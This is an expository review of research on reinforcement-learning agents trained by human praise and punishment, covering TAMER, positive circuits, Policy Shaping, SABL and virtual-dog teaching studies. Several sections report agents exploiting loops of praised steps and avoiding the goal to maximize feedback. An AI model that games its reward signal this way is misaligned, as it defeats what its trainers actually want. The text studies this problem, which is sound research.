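The weight β shrinks by 2% after every attempt. After 100 attempts it is about 13% of its starting value, and the agent relies mostly on its own experience. A similar method, control sharing, lets the trainer's model choose the action outright with a probability that shrinks at the same rate.

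With the typical trainer's model, several of the eight methods beat both TAMER alone and Sarsa alone, in total reward over the 500 attempts and in performance at the end. Almost all the methods that finished ahead of Sarsa also finished ahead of Sarsa agents given twice as many attempts. With the best trainer's model, only action biasing and control sharing collected more total reward than TAMER alone. Knox and Stone tried several settings for most methods and reported the best one, which probably makes the combinations look a little better than they are.

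In 2012 Knox and Stone retested four of the methods on mountain car and on cart pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced. Action biasing and control sharing beat both TAMER and Sarsa on every measure in both tasks. Adding the predicted feedback to the programmed reward, the method researchers had most often suggested, made no significant difference on cart pole even at its best setting. They concluded that a trainer's feedback helps most when it influences which actions the agent tries, and least when it alters the values the agent learns from its own experience.

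One of the weaker methods from 2010 used the model of the trainer's feedback only to rate states, scoring each by the highest feedback predicted for any action there. It barely helped, which suggests that the feedback indicated which action was better in a given state but carried little information about which states were good to be in. Both results are evidence against treating approval as reward. However, the trainers in the mountain-car experiment had been teaching TAMER agents, which don't use information about the value of states, and Knox and Stone point out that the trainers may have adapted to that.

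All of these methods required the trainer to finish before the agent began learning on its own. The 2012 paper also introduced a version in which the trainer can step in at any time. It tracks the kinds of situation in which training recently took place, gives the model of the trainer's feedback more influence there, and lets that influence fade when training stops. One of the researchers trained it in sessions of about 8 minutes for mountain car and 15 for cart pole. The combined agents outperformed Sarsa in every condition, and on cart pole even the weakest of them collected almost twice Sarsa's reward. With only three runs per condition, though, the differences were not statistically significant.

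### A policy without a goal

TAMER's model stores which actions earn approval, but not what the trainer was trying to achieve. Nexi's program received the distance and direction of an object that the trainer could move, and chose between turning left, turning right, moving forward and staying still. To teach the robot to approach the object, the trainer had to convey that it should turn left when the object was on the left, move forward when the object was straight ahead, and so on. The finished model did not record that the aim was to be near the object.

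Knox and Stone describe myopic learning as forcing the trainer to micromanage. An agent with a long horizon could in principle learn from a much simpler signal, such as 0 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step, and might find a better route than the trainer knew. If something blocked the usual route, it could look for another. A myopic agent would keep taking the turn that used to earn praise until the trainer taught it a new one. Features that generalize, as in Tetris, let the trainer make fewer judgments, but the trainer still has to cover every kind of situation.

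Judging each step has an advantage for teaching behavior that has no end goal. Knox taught Nexi five behaviors by changing only the feedback, including a "toy tantrum" in which it turned from side to side whenever the object was not in front of it. That behavior would be harder to teach by rewarding an outcome. In 2012, Knox and Stone also began to test whether a long horizon works with the feedback people actually give.

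### Showing the trainer how the agent is doing

Because the method needs so many judgments, trainers have to keep giving feedback. In 2013 Li and colleagues tested whether information about the agent would encourage people to continue. They had 51 volunteers train Tetris agents over the internet, for as long as they liked within a week. Of these, 16 had the ordinary display, 16 saw a bar chart of the lines cleared in each game, and 19 saw a chart of the agent's uncertainty. The uncertainty depended on how different the current board was from the three most similar boards that had already received feedback. All the agents used the same learning algorithm, which had no access to the charts.

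Trainers gave 165% more feedback with the performance chart than with the ordinary display, and 390% more with the uncertainty chart. Yet agents trained with the uncertainty chart had the lowest scores, clearing an average of 645 lines per game, compared with 927 for the ordinary display and 1,242 for the performance chart. None of these differences in score was statistically significant, so the evidence that the charts affected learning is much weaker than the evidence that they increased feedback.

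Li and colleagues suspect that trainers who saw the uncertainty chart were trying to shrink the bars rather than improve the agent's play. Pressing either key on an unfamiliar board would shrink a bar, even if the feedback was wrong. Consistent with this, these trainers gave feedback on a wider range of boards, including many with the stack highest in the middle, where feedback was probably less useful. Li and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which an agent was designed to choose worse actions whenever feedback became sparse. It received feedback more often than an ordinary TAMER agent but performed worse.

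These results suggest that a trainer's feedback depends on more than the state and the action. A trainer might respond to a placement on one occasion and stay silent about the same placement on the same board on another, depending on the chart beside it. TAMER cannot represent that difference, but because it ignores silence, it does not treat every missing signal as a judgment.

The 2020 study with Mario was much larger. It involved 561 visitors to the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, and the researchers analyzed data from 498 of them. Each trained an agent for up to 15 minutes. Feedback rose at first and then fell sharply. Some visitors saw a leaderboard comparing their agent with those of family or friends training in the same room. The leaderboard did not significantly increase feedback, but it significantly improved the agents' final scores and helped the best trainers most.

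Many agents' scores also fell partway through training. Li and colleagues observed that trainers often began by teaching Mario to run to the right, which earns most of the points, and then moved on to things like picking up mushrooms, which earns none. The agent then had to unlearn some of its running. Some of these agents were presumably learning what their trainers now wanted, even as their game scores fell.

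## 2012 to 2015: why maximizing feedback over the long run fails

Raising the discount factor γ lets an agent plan further ahead, which could free its trainer from micromanaging it. Knox and Stone tried this in experiments published between 2012 and 2015. In tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal, planning further ahead usually made the agent avoid the goal.

### The corridor, worked out

The corridor from the first section shows why. The agent starts five steps from the door, the trainer gives +1 for each step toward it and nothing for a step back, and the exercise ends at the door. With γ = 0.99, an agent that walks straight there collects:

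1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ ≈ 4.90

An agent that steps forward and back forever collects +1 on every other step:

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²) ≈ 50

Pacing is therefore worth about ten times as much as arriving. The agent can do slightly better, earning about 51.7, by walking to the last cell before the door and pacing there. The trainer would see it come up to the door and then back away. With γ = 0, the agent walks in, as the TAMER agent did.

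The trainer could give a larger reward for the last step, but at γ = 0.99 that reward would have to be nearly 50 for the agent to take the step. At γ = 1 no finite reward is large enough, because the rewards for pacing add up to infinity.

Punishing the steps back works better. If each step back earns −1, pacing is worth 1 − γ + γ² − γ³ + …, which equals 1/(1 + γ), or about 0.50, and the agent goes to the door. But the trainer has very little room for error. If she misses one step back in twenty, the agent learns to expect −0.95 instead of −1. For an agent next to the door, backing away and pacing is then worth about 2, while going in is worth 1.

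In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone named this the positive circuits problem. A positive circuit is a loop of behavior that collects net positive feedback on each pass. Designers of programmed rewards already knew about such loops, which Randløv and Alstrøm discussed in 1998 in work on teaching a program to ride a simulated bicycle. A programmer who finds one can rewrite the reward, but a trainer with two keys may not know there is anything to fix.

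### Trainers give more praise than punishment

Positive circuits are likely if trainers praise more than they punish, and most do. Sophie's trainers had favored praise, and Knox and Stone found the same in data from 27 people who had taught TAMER agents to play Tetris and 19 who had taught them mountain car. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive feedback than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Good performance does not explain this, since all eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game also gave more praise than punishment.

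Knox and Stone also used the mountain-car data for a test that needed no new trainers. They fitted a model to each of the 19 trainers' feedback, froze it, and used its predictions as the reward for a Sarsa agent. They tried 15 discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1. Each agent had 4,000 attempts to learn, and an attempt ended after 400 actions if the car had not reached the goal. At γ = 1, the car never reached the goal in time during the last 500 attempts with any of the 19 models. At γ = 0.99, the same was true for 18 of them.

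These agents were succeeding at their learning objective. With all 19 models, the agent collected more predicted feedback per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Many of the γ = 1 agents drove well at first, but their performance quickly collapsed, presumably once they had found a loop that yielded more predicted feedback than reaching the goal. Knox and Stone watched agents trained on five of the models, and each cycled through roughly the same states until time ran out.

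However, the 19 people had been teaching agents with γ = 0. They might have given different feedback to an agent that planned ahead, and finding out required live training.

### Live trainers and five discount factors

For the live study, Knox and Stone built an agent that they later named VI-TAMER. It learns a model Ĥ of the trainer's feedback, as TAMER does, and plans with that model by value iteration, a standard method. The agent has a map of its world, so it can predict the state s′ that each action leads to. It keeps an estimate V of the long-run value of every state and updates each one repeatedly:

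V(s) ← maxₐ [Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′)]

A sweep is one pass over all the states. Suppose a VI-TAMER agent in the corridor has learned to expect +1 for steps forward and 0 for steps back, and all its values start at 0. After the first sweep, every cell has a value of 1. After the second, the cell two steps from the door has a value of 1.99. In the third sweep, going in from the cell next to the door is worth 1 and stepping back is worth 0.99 × 1.99, or 1.97, so the agent already favors stepping back.

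VI-TAMER made a sweep every 20 milliseconds, or about 40 between actions, so it could follow an almost optimal plan within a few steps of any change in the trainer's feedback. This speed let Knox and Stone attribute a failure to the learning objective rather than to slow learning. VI-TAMER also updated its model after steps without feedback, treating silence as zero, whereas the original TAMER ignored those steps.

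The task was a maze of 30 cells in which a simulated robot frog, Kermitbot, had to find water. The shortest route took 19 steps. Online workers first steered the frog and then practiced training it. Each worker then trained one agent, with a randomly assigned discount factor, until it had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. Workers whose agents were in the faster half earned 25% more.

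| Discount factor γ | Trainers | Agents that reached the water all five times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 7 | 1 to 3 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 |

Knox and Stone published these success rates as a bar chart. The exact counts in the table are the ones that match their significance tests, and the range for γ = 0.99 follows from their statement that success declined steadily as γ rose. The groups were small, but the results at γ = 0.9 and γ = 1 were significantly worse than at γ = 0.

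They then searched the model of each trainer's feedback for positive circuits, which are loops whose total feedback is positive, and found at least one in 35 of the 42 models, or 83.3%. (A summary earlier in the same article gives 86.6%, which does not correspond to any whole number of the 42 trainers.) The models from all ten trainers at γ = 0 contained a positive circuit, yet all ten agents succeeded, because a positive circuit does not harm an agent that considers only the next signal.

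### Trainers adapt, but not enough

Trainers adjusted their feedback to the agents they were given. At γ = 0, every trainer gave mostly positive feedback, as did five of the eight at γ = 0.7. At γ = 0.99 and γ = 1, most gave mostly negative feedback, which no earlier study had reported. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group wrote afterwards that the robot barely responded to the reward key and that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked."

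In this study, the agents that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than any of the more successful agents in the same group. The highest ratio at which an agent still reached the water fell as γ rose.

Knox and Stone suggest two reasons why successful trainers at high γ gave such negative feedback. Trainers who gave more positive feedback tended to fail, which left the more negative ones among the successes, and the agents' behavior pushed trainers to become more negative. The first reason cannot fully explain the pattern, because feedback was also more negative at higher γ across all trainers, including those who failed. Since the researchers had assigned the discount factors at random, that difference was probably a reaction to the agents.

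The reaction was often too weak. Half of the trainers who gave mostly negative feedback still created a positive circuit. The seven trainers who avoided creating one all gave less than 0.63 units of praise for each unit of punishment.

If every signal is negative, an agent that maximizes long-run feedback will try to end the attempt as soon as possible, and in this maze it could only do that by reaching the water. This is a strange way to teach, because the trainer can punish good and bad steps alike and still get the right behavior. A designer could do the same for the trainer by shifting all feedback below zero, but Knox and Stone rejected that approach because it assumes that every way of ending the task is a good one.

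### A task that does not end

The agent avoids the door because the praise stops once it gets there. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), Knox and Stone therefore sent the agent straight back to the start when it reached the door, and had its algorithm treat everything that followed as a consequence of reaching it. For the agent, this turned an episodic task into a continuing one.

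In the corridor, an agent that always walks forward now receives +1 on every step forever, for a discounted return of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99. The return from pacing is still about 50, so walking forward is now better, even though the trainer has not changed her feedback.

The change also makes a trainer's general generosity harmless, at least for an agent that finds the best policy. If a trainer adds the same amount to every signal in a continuing task, every policy gains equally, so the best one stays the best. In an episodic task, the same addition favors policies that take longer to finish.

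Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment in this form with 107 trainers. At γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 agents reached the water all five times, the highest rate of any group. At γ = 0.9, 14 of 20 did. The groups with γ below 1 did not differ significantly from one another. At γ = 1, 12 of 23 agents succeeded. Designers normally avoid γ = 1 in continuing tasks because total feedback can then be infinite for both good and bad policies. As far as Knox and Stone knew, the experiment was the first in which an agent with a long horizon learned successfully from a live trainer's feedback.

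Trainers also no longer had to be stern. In the groups with γ of 0.9 or less, the more successful agents had received proportionally more praise. At γ = 0.99, there was no significant relationship between praise and success.

Another way to remove the problem is to change the value assigned to what follows the end of the task. Standard algorithms set this value to zero, which is less than the agent can expect if it keeps going and receives more praise. Knox and Stone considered making the value positive and pointed out that sending the agent back to the start has the same effect as setting it to what the agent can expect from a new attempt.

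Researchers in adversarial imitation learning, where a program infers a reward from an expert's recorded behavior, later found much the same problem. Some common formulas make the inferred reward positive at every step, and *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) reports that agents then keep collecting reward without trying to do the task. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) analyzes a case similar to the corridor, in which an agent copies the expert for a while and then alternates between a correct action and a wrong one. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* addresses the problem by learning a reward for the state after the task ends instead of fixing it at zero. According to *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021), this removes the bias but turns a task that ends into one that formally never does.

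The problem can also arise when people compare pairs of clips instead of scoring single actions. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines programs that learn a score for each action from such comparisons and then treat the scores as rewards. If errors in the scores give some loop a positive total, the agent again has no reason to finish.

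### Had the agent learned the goal or only the route?

If agents with γ = 0 and γ = 0.99 do equally well in a continuing task, the simpler γ = 0 might be the better choice, unless the long horizon teaches the agents something more. To find out whether it had, Knox and Stone took the agents that had reached the water five times within 300 steps and tested them in situations that differed from their training.

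In the first test, each agent started from ten cells off the shortest route. Agents trained at higher discount factors found the water more often, and 18 of the 19 trained at γ = 0.99 found it from all ten cells. Knox and Stone caution that these agents may have spent more time in those cells during training. The agents may also have found the water without having learned that it matters. An agent that has a map and has learned that a certain path earns praise will return to that path from anywhere nearby, and the path leads to the water.

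In a second, harder test, Knox and Stone blocked the usual route with an obstacle two cells before the water, so the agent had to find a detour. At γ = 0.99, 9 of 19 agents reached the water within 100 steps, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9, 1 of 12 at γ = 1, and none at values below 0.9. This is better evidence that some agents had learned to value reaching the water and not only the steps along the way.

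The result is still notable because the trainers had no instructions to reward the goal itself. Many described strategies that amounted to approving correct moves and disapproving wrong ones, which specifies a policy rather than a goal.

### When the agent cannot plan over every state

VI-TAMER can sweep through all of its states 40 times per step because there are only 30 of them. This is impossible in a large task, and most algorithms concentrate their updates on states near the agent's current position. To test the effect of focusing on nearby states, Knox and Stone replaced the sweeps with a search that simulated different sequences of up to 40 steps from the agent's current position. They called this version aVI-TAMER and tested it on the same maze with γ = 0.99. Training now lasted until the agent had reached the water ten times or taken 450 steps.

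Performance fell sharply, even in the continuing version. VI-TAMER agents first reached the water after a median of 70 steps and aVI-TAMER agents after 250. The aVI-TAMER agents were also far less likely to reach it ten times. aVI-TAMER made fewer updates per step, a median of 589 compared with 4,800, but Knox and Stone doubt that this was the reason, because four times as many updates would have extended an exhaustive search by less than one step.

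They suspect the trainers' generosity was causing trouble again, in a different way. All values start at zero. If a trainer mostly gives praise, the values of the cells around the agent rise, while the cells near the water stay at zero because the agent has never been there or included them in its search. Familiar cells therefore look better than unexplored ones, so the agent keeps returning to them and updates them even more. The trainer can't correct this by praising steps near the water until the agent gets there.

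Maps of the values that the two algorithms learned from the same recorded sessions fit this account, but the correlations support it less. If generosity was the cause, the more generous trainers should have done worse, yet praise and success were not significantly related in the continuing version with aVI-TAMER. That group had only 19 trainers, so a real relationship could easily have gone undetected.

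Designers often encourage exploration by starting all values high, so that unvisited states look attractive. Knox and Stone expected this to work badly with a live trainer, because the agent would try nearly everything, including actions the trainer had just punished, and would seem unable to learn. They thought starting from a rough estimate of the trainer's average feedback might work, but did not test it.

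Making the task continuing did not clearly help aVI-TAMER. It did help in mountain car, where Knox and Stone repeated their earlier test with the 19 recorded trainers and returned the car to the start after each success. The car performed better than in the episodic version at every discount factor from 0.3 upward, and at γ = 0.99 it took an average of 153 fewer steps per attempt. Performance was still poor above γ = 0.9. Average performance was best at γ = 0.7, where it was slightly but not significantly better than at γ = 0.

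In *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration*, Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019) tried to solve the exploration problem by having the trainer first steer the agent to the goal once. The maze and search method were similar, but the program inferred an initial model of the trainer's feedback from the demonstration. At γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, agents then learned the best route in three or four attempts, compared with five to eight without the demonstration.

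This result is encouraging, but the only trainer was one of the researchers, who trained ten agents in each condition. The trainer also gave mostly negative feedback at every discount factor, even γ = 0, so the experiment does not show whether a demonstration would keep an agent from failing when its trainer gives mostly positive feedback.

### Adding a way to fail

In the original maze, a trainer could succeed by punishing everything, because the water was the only way out. Knox and Stone removed this option by adding a black pit closer to the start than the water. An agent that only minimized punishment would now do best by entering the pit. They tested both algorithms at γ = 0.99 in both versions of the task, with 14 to 16 trainers in each of the four groups.

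VI-TAMER in the continuing task again did best. Significantly more of its agents reached the water ten times than when VI-TAMER was used in the task where reaching the pit or the water ended the attempt. Its advantage over aVI-TAMER in the continuing task was smaller than before. Its agents first reached the water significantly sooner than aVI-TAMER's, but the number that reached it ten times did not differ significantly.

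In the episodic version, significantly more agents reached the water ten times with aVI-TAMER, the weaker planner, than with VI-TAMER. Knox and Stone attribute this to aVI-TAMER being less likely to find the positive circuits in its trainer's feedback. This fits the collapses in mountain car, where agents performed well until they became better at maximizing feedback. A designer who tests a mediocre learner may therefore see good behavior that a stronger learner would lose.

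Knox and Stone had also predicted that the pit would increase the continuing task's advantage for aVI-TAMER, but it did not. They suggest that the pit may have helped these agents explore by giving them a nearer place to reach first, from which they could learn about the surrounding cells.

### What Knox and Stone recommended

The experiments justified the steep discounting that the designers of Cobot, Sophie and the arm controller had chosen. Knox and Stone found the same choice in every previous project they knew of, though they had to email some of the researchers to ask for their discount factors. Nobody seems to have remarked on the pattern before.

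They advised that if a trainer might want to teach a task with a goal, the agent should either learn myopically or treat the task as continuing. For practical applications they recommended myopic learning, since few real tasks are small enough for an agent to plan over every state. They considered long horizons more promising for research.

They cautioned that the results might not generalize, since all the live experiments used one small maze and one pair of keys, and different instructions or a different interface might have changed how people trained. They used the term "human reward" throughout, but acknowledged in 2012 that the field might need another name for trainers' feedback if γ = 0 turned out to be the right choice in general.

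## 2013 to 2019: feedback read as a message about the right action

Knox and Stone avoided positive circuits by shortening the agent's horizon or making the task continuing, but they still treated a trainer's signal as an amount for the agent to predict or collect. Other researchers argued that the signal is a message in which +1 means "that was right" and −1 means "that was wrong".

The agent must work out which action the trainer considers right, which is hard because people make mistakes, contradict themselves and often give no feedback.

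### From labels to probabilities

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), treated each signal as a label on the action the agent had just taken. They assumed that a label agrees with the best policy with probability C, which they called the consistency of the feedback. Before any feedback, the odds that an action is right are 1 to 1. Each "right" label multiplies those odds by C/(1 − C), and each "wrong" label divides them by the same amount. If Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is optimal is:

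C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, each label changes the odds by a factor of 4. One "right" label gives a probability of 0.80 that the action is right, and two give 0.94. With a less reliable trainer, at C = 0.55, two "right" labels give only 0.60. At C = 0.5 the labels are random, and the probability stays at 0.5.

Only the difference between the counts matters, so ten "right" labels and eight "wrong" ones have the same effect as two "right" labels alone. This follows from the assumption that the trainer's errors are independent. But Cederborg, Grover and colleagues point out in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015) that a person who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again, in which case repeated labels deserve less weight than the formula gives them.

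The formula is applied to each action separately, so it allows several right actions in one state. For their experiments, Griffith and colleagues assumed that the trainer considers only one action right in each state. The probability of an action is then proportional to C^Δ for that action times (1 − C)^Δ for each other action. Suppose the agent in the corridor has received "right" twice for stepping forward and "wrong" once for stepping back. At C = 0.8, the probability that the trainer wants it to step forward is 0.985, because criticism of one action counts as evidence for the other.

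A running total of +1s and −1s resembles a sum of rewards, but the agent uses the totals only to compare actions in the same state. It never adds totals from successive steps, so it has no extra incentive to follow a loop of praised steps.

Griffith and colleagues called their algorithm Advise. It is not HCRL in the strict sense, because the agent also learned from a programmed reward, the game's score. To choose an action, the agent multiplied the probability from the labels by the probability from its own experience. If the odds from experience were 4 to 1 for stepping back and the odds from the labels were 16 to 1 for stepping forward, the combined odds would be 4 to 1 for stepping forward.

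They tested Advise on small versions of the video games *Pac-Man* and *Frogger* with a simulated teacher. A person marked the best action in every state beforehand, and the experimenters then varied how often the teacher gave a label and how often the label was correct. The table compares Advise with three other ways of using the same feedback. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than one learning from the game alone, and 1 is the maximum.

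| Method | Pac-Man, perfect labels | Frogger, perfect labels | Pac-Man, imperfect labels | Frogger, imperfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Feedback added to the reward | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

The perfect teacher labeled every action correctly. The imperfect one labeled half of the actions and was right 80% of the time. Griffith and colleagues also tried a teacher that labeled only a tenth of the actions and one whose labels were right only 55% of the time. Advise stayed close to or above the agent without a teacher in both cases, while control sharing fell far below it in one of them. (The headings and the settings in the published table disagree about which one.)

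The comparison somewhat favors Advise, which received the true value of C, while the other methods kept settings tuned for perfect feedback. Griffith and colleagues argue that this is the advantage of their approach, since C depends only on the trainer, whereas the other settings also depend on the size of the game. In a larger version of *Frogger* with 33,360 states and all settings unchanged, only Advise still helped noticeably.

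The value of C that Advise assumes can also be wrong. When the true value was 0.8, an agent that assumed 0.55 learned almost nothing from the feedback. An agent that assumed 1.0 learned faster in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can produce a bad policy, especially when labels are rare.

These tests could not show whether people give feedback that suits the algorithm. The simulated teacher's errors followed Advise's own error model, and every label was applied to the action it was about, so the tests did not involve credit assignment. Advise also keeps separate counts for each state, so a judgment about one state does not carry over to similar ones. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, later used a neural network to generalize between states, though they too tested it in simulation.

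### Human teachers in place of simulated ones

Cederborg and colleagues tried the method with 26 volunteers. Everyone watched the same videos of Pac-Man on two boards and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Pac-Man paused after each move to give them time to judge it. A learning agent then played 1,000 games using the game's score and one volunteer's labels, with C set to 0.7.

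The researchers expected the volunteers to do worse than a simulated teacher that knew a winning policy, but the volunteers did better. On one board, agents averaged 426 points per game without a teacher, 444 with the simulated teacher and 462 with the volunteers. On the other board, the averages were 354, 372 and 413.

The volunteers seem to have beaten the simulated teacher because it marked every departure from its own winning policy as wrong, while they approved of other ways to win. The simulated teacher was therefore narrower than an ideal one. Even so, the result counts against the assumption that a trainer has only one right action in mind. Cederborg and colleagues had used the formula that allows several right actions.

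The volunteers were silent after about 30% of the actions. When the researchers had the agent count silence as a "right" label, it learned faster. They also showed the volunteers mirror images of the same videos, this time telling half of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Counting silence as approval still worked better, even for volunteers who had been told that silence meant disapproval. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues describe this study as showing that the agent must interpret silence the way its trainers expect, but that description does not match the result.

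The experimenters had played the games in the videos themselves, so most of the moves were reasonable. Cederborg and colleagues found that labeling every move "right", with no teacher at all, worked significantly better than labeling every move "wrong". An agent that counts silence as approval would therefore have done well here even if silence carried no information, so the experiment doesn't show that silence generally means approval.

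### Silence can mean yes or no

What a trainer's silence means depends on whether the trainer mostly praises or mostly punishes. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of dog trainers who often give treats and rarely punish, so that withholding a treat serves as criticism.

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), presented an algorithm called SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), which models a trainer with three probabilities. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after an action they judge right with probability μ⁺, and stays silent after one they judge wrong with probability μ⁻. Silence therefore follows a right action with probability (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ and a wrong action with probability εμ⁺ + (1 −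 ε)μ⁻.

The table shows the result for three kinds of trainer, assuming ε = 0.1 and an action equally likely to be right or wrong before the silence.

| Trainer | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Silence after a right action | Silence after a wrong action | Probability that the action was right, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises and punishes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Mostly praises | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
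| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

SABL treats explicit praise and punishment as Policy Shaping does, with C equal to 1 − ε. It multiplies together the evidence from every signal and every silence, then takes the action the trainer most probably wants.

An agent does not usually know its trainer's habits in advance. An extended version, I-SABL, infers them. If explicit feedback has already made clear which action is right in some situations, the agent can check how often the trainer was silent after right and wrong actions there, and use the answer to interpret silences elsewhere. The algorithm alternates between estimating the habits and estimating the policy until the policy stops changing. For each situation, it chooses the action with the highest value of:

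α × (praises − punishments) + β × silences

The weight α is positive as long as the trainer is right more often than wrong. The weight β is negative for a trainer who mostly praises and positive for one who mostly punishes. *Learning Something from Nothing* (2014), another paper on this research, notes that such inferences depend on the trainer being consistent.

Loftin and colleagues tested both algorithms online with university students and amateur dog trainers. Participants taught an animated dog to chase rats away from a field. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points, and the dog had to run up, down, left or right to meet it. In 93 of the 227 training sessions, trainers usually praised right actions and punished wrong ones. They mostly praised in 125, mostly punished in 6, and did little of either in 3. The 2014 paper gives these as numbers of participants, but the later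 paper corrects this to sessions, which fits the fact that only 169 people took part.

In one study, Loftin and colleagues compared SABL with two algorithms that treated feedback as numeric reward. One ignored silence, as TAMER does, and the other counted it as zero, as Cobot did. The dog learned the right response to all 12 positions in 53% of sessions with SABL, compared with 17% and 19% for the other two. SABL also needed significantly fewer actions to get three quarters of the responses right, and to get all of them right. The numbers of actions appear only in bar charts, where every average is below 120, or about four minutes of training.

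SABL was set to assume a trainer who praises and punishes equally, whose silence carries no information, so this advantage must have come from how the algorithms handled explicit signals. For example, SABL counted only the last signal after each action, so trainers could correct a slip, while the other two algorithms added up every key press. The study does not show which difference mattered.

A second study, with 43 participants, is better evidence about silence because it compared SABL with I-SABL. The dog learned all 12 responses in 50% of sessions with I-SABL and 23% with SABL, and I-SABL needed significantly fewer actions to do so. The two algorithms learned half or three quarters of the responses about equally fast, as expected, since I-SABL needs some explicit feedback before it can infer what a silence means.

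SABL had done much better in the first study. Loftin and colleagues attribute its decline to the larger share of dog trainers in the second, who were more likely to praise right actions and ignore wrong ones. Such trainers convey much of their meaning by staying silent, and SABL did not learn from silence.

In the rat task, where the dog ran did not affect where the next rat appeared, so there were no positive circuits to exploit. These studies therefore compared ways of learning from single judgments and could not show how people teach a sequence of actions.

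### A test with virtual dogs

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked directly whether people use feedback as reward or as a message. Participants taught a cartoon dog to walk to a house along a path, without entering the garden beside it. The dog started in the bottom left corner of a nine-tile map, and the right route was up, up, right, right. After each step, participants moved a slider between a mild electric shock and a few treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. The researchers coded the responses from −1 to +1.

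The test was a loop in which the dog goes up, up and right along the path, then down, down and left through the garden to where it started. Four of these steps are right and two are wrong, so feedback that labels each step gives the loop a positive total reward. A trainer whose dog maximizes reward has to avoid this, for example by rewarding only the dog's arrival at the house.

In the first experiment, 39 people each judged 24 isolated steps by 24 different dogs. For 36 of them, the feedback around the loop added up to a positive total, and the average was +1.20. About nine in ten also said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing. They seemed to think that dogs weigh later rewards against earlier punishments, but they did not take this into account when teaching.

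The slider mixed praise and scolding, which may naturally be messages, with treats and shocks, which may naturally be rewards. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiment with the two kinds of feedback separated. Of 80 people, half used a scale with only physical feedback, from a shock to a biscuit, and half used one with only words. Feedback from 36 of the 40 people in the physical group and 35 of the 40 in the verbal group contained a loop worth exploiting.

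In the second experiment of 2015, 37 people taught a single dog for eight "game days". The researchers had programmed the dog to improve whatever feedback it received, and it performed perfectly on days six and seven. On the last day it walked the loop, and 24 of the 37 still gave it a positive total, though the average had dropped to +0.67.

After each day, these participants rated the dog's current ability, and their ratings had a mean correlation of 0.93 with the probability that the program would choose the right step. They were probably worse at judging how much the dog had improved since the day before. The 2015 paper gives a correlation of 0.85 for that, but the 2019 analysis of the same data gives only 0.44.

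Both experiments count against the idea that people design their feedback for an agent that maximizes it over the long run, but not against TAMER, because the two readings lead to the same behavior when γ = 0, as Ho and colleagues note. It is also possible that participants intended their feedback as reward and failed to notice the loop, a mistake that even specialists make when they program rewards.

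### Teaching a learner that exploits the loop

People who had simply overlooked the loop might correct their feedback after seeing a dog exploit it. The 2019 paper tested this with dogs that actually learned. In each of three experiments, 180 people taught one of six learning algorithms for ten game days of up to ten steps each. Four of the algorithms maximized reward. Two of these were forms of Q-learning, and the other two planned ahead with a map, much like VI-TAMER.

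The other two algorithms treated feedback as evidence about the trainer's target policy. One first assigned equal probability to all 2,592 possible policies on the map. After each signal, it raised the probability of policies that agreed with the trainer's judgment and lowered that of the rest. When the trainer did nothing, the probabilities stayed the same. Treats counted for more than praise. In the terms of Policy Shaping, C was about 0.88 for a treat and about 0.73 for praise.

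Every kind of learner learned to stay on the path, but only those that treated feedback as evidence reliably went into the house. The reward-maximizers tended to stay outside and collect praise for walking along the path. In the experiment where all dogs sometimes took random steps, the planners did worse than the Q-learners. Ho and colleagues point out that the reward-maximizers that came closest to learning the task did so because they were worse at maximizing reward.

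In simulations, all four reward-maximizers learned the task within the ten days from a teacher that gave a large reward at the house, punished entering the garden or walking backward, and gave nothing for progress along the path. Human trainers could have given the same feedback, but they didn't shift toward it. They rewarded correct steps along the path about as much when the dog was exploiting those rewards as when it was not. In one experiment they gave slightly more reward to the planners than to the Q-learners, and in another they gave slightly more to the reward-maximizers for steps close to the house. The results were similar when the learner was a four-year-old boy whom participants taught to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

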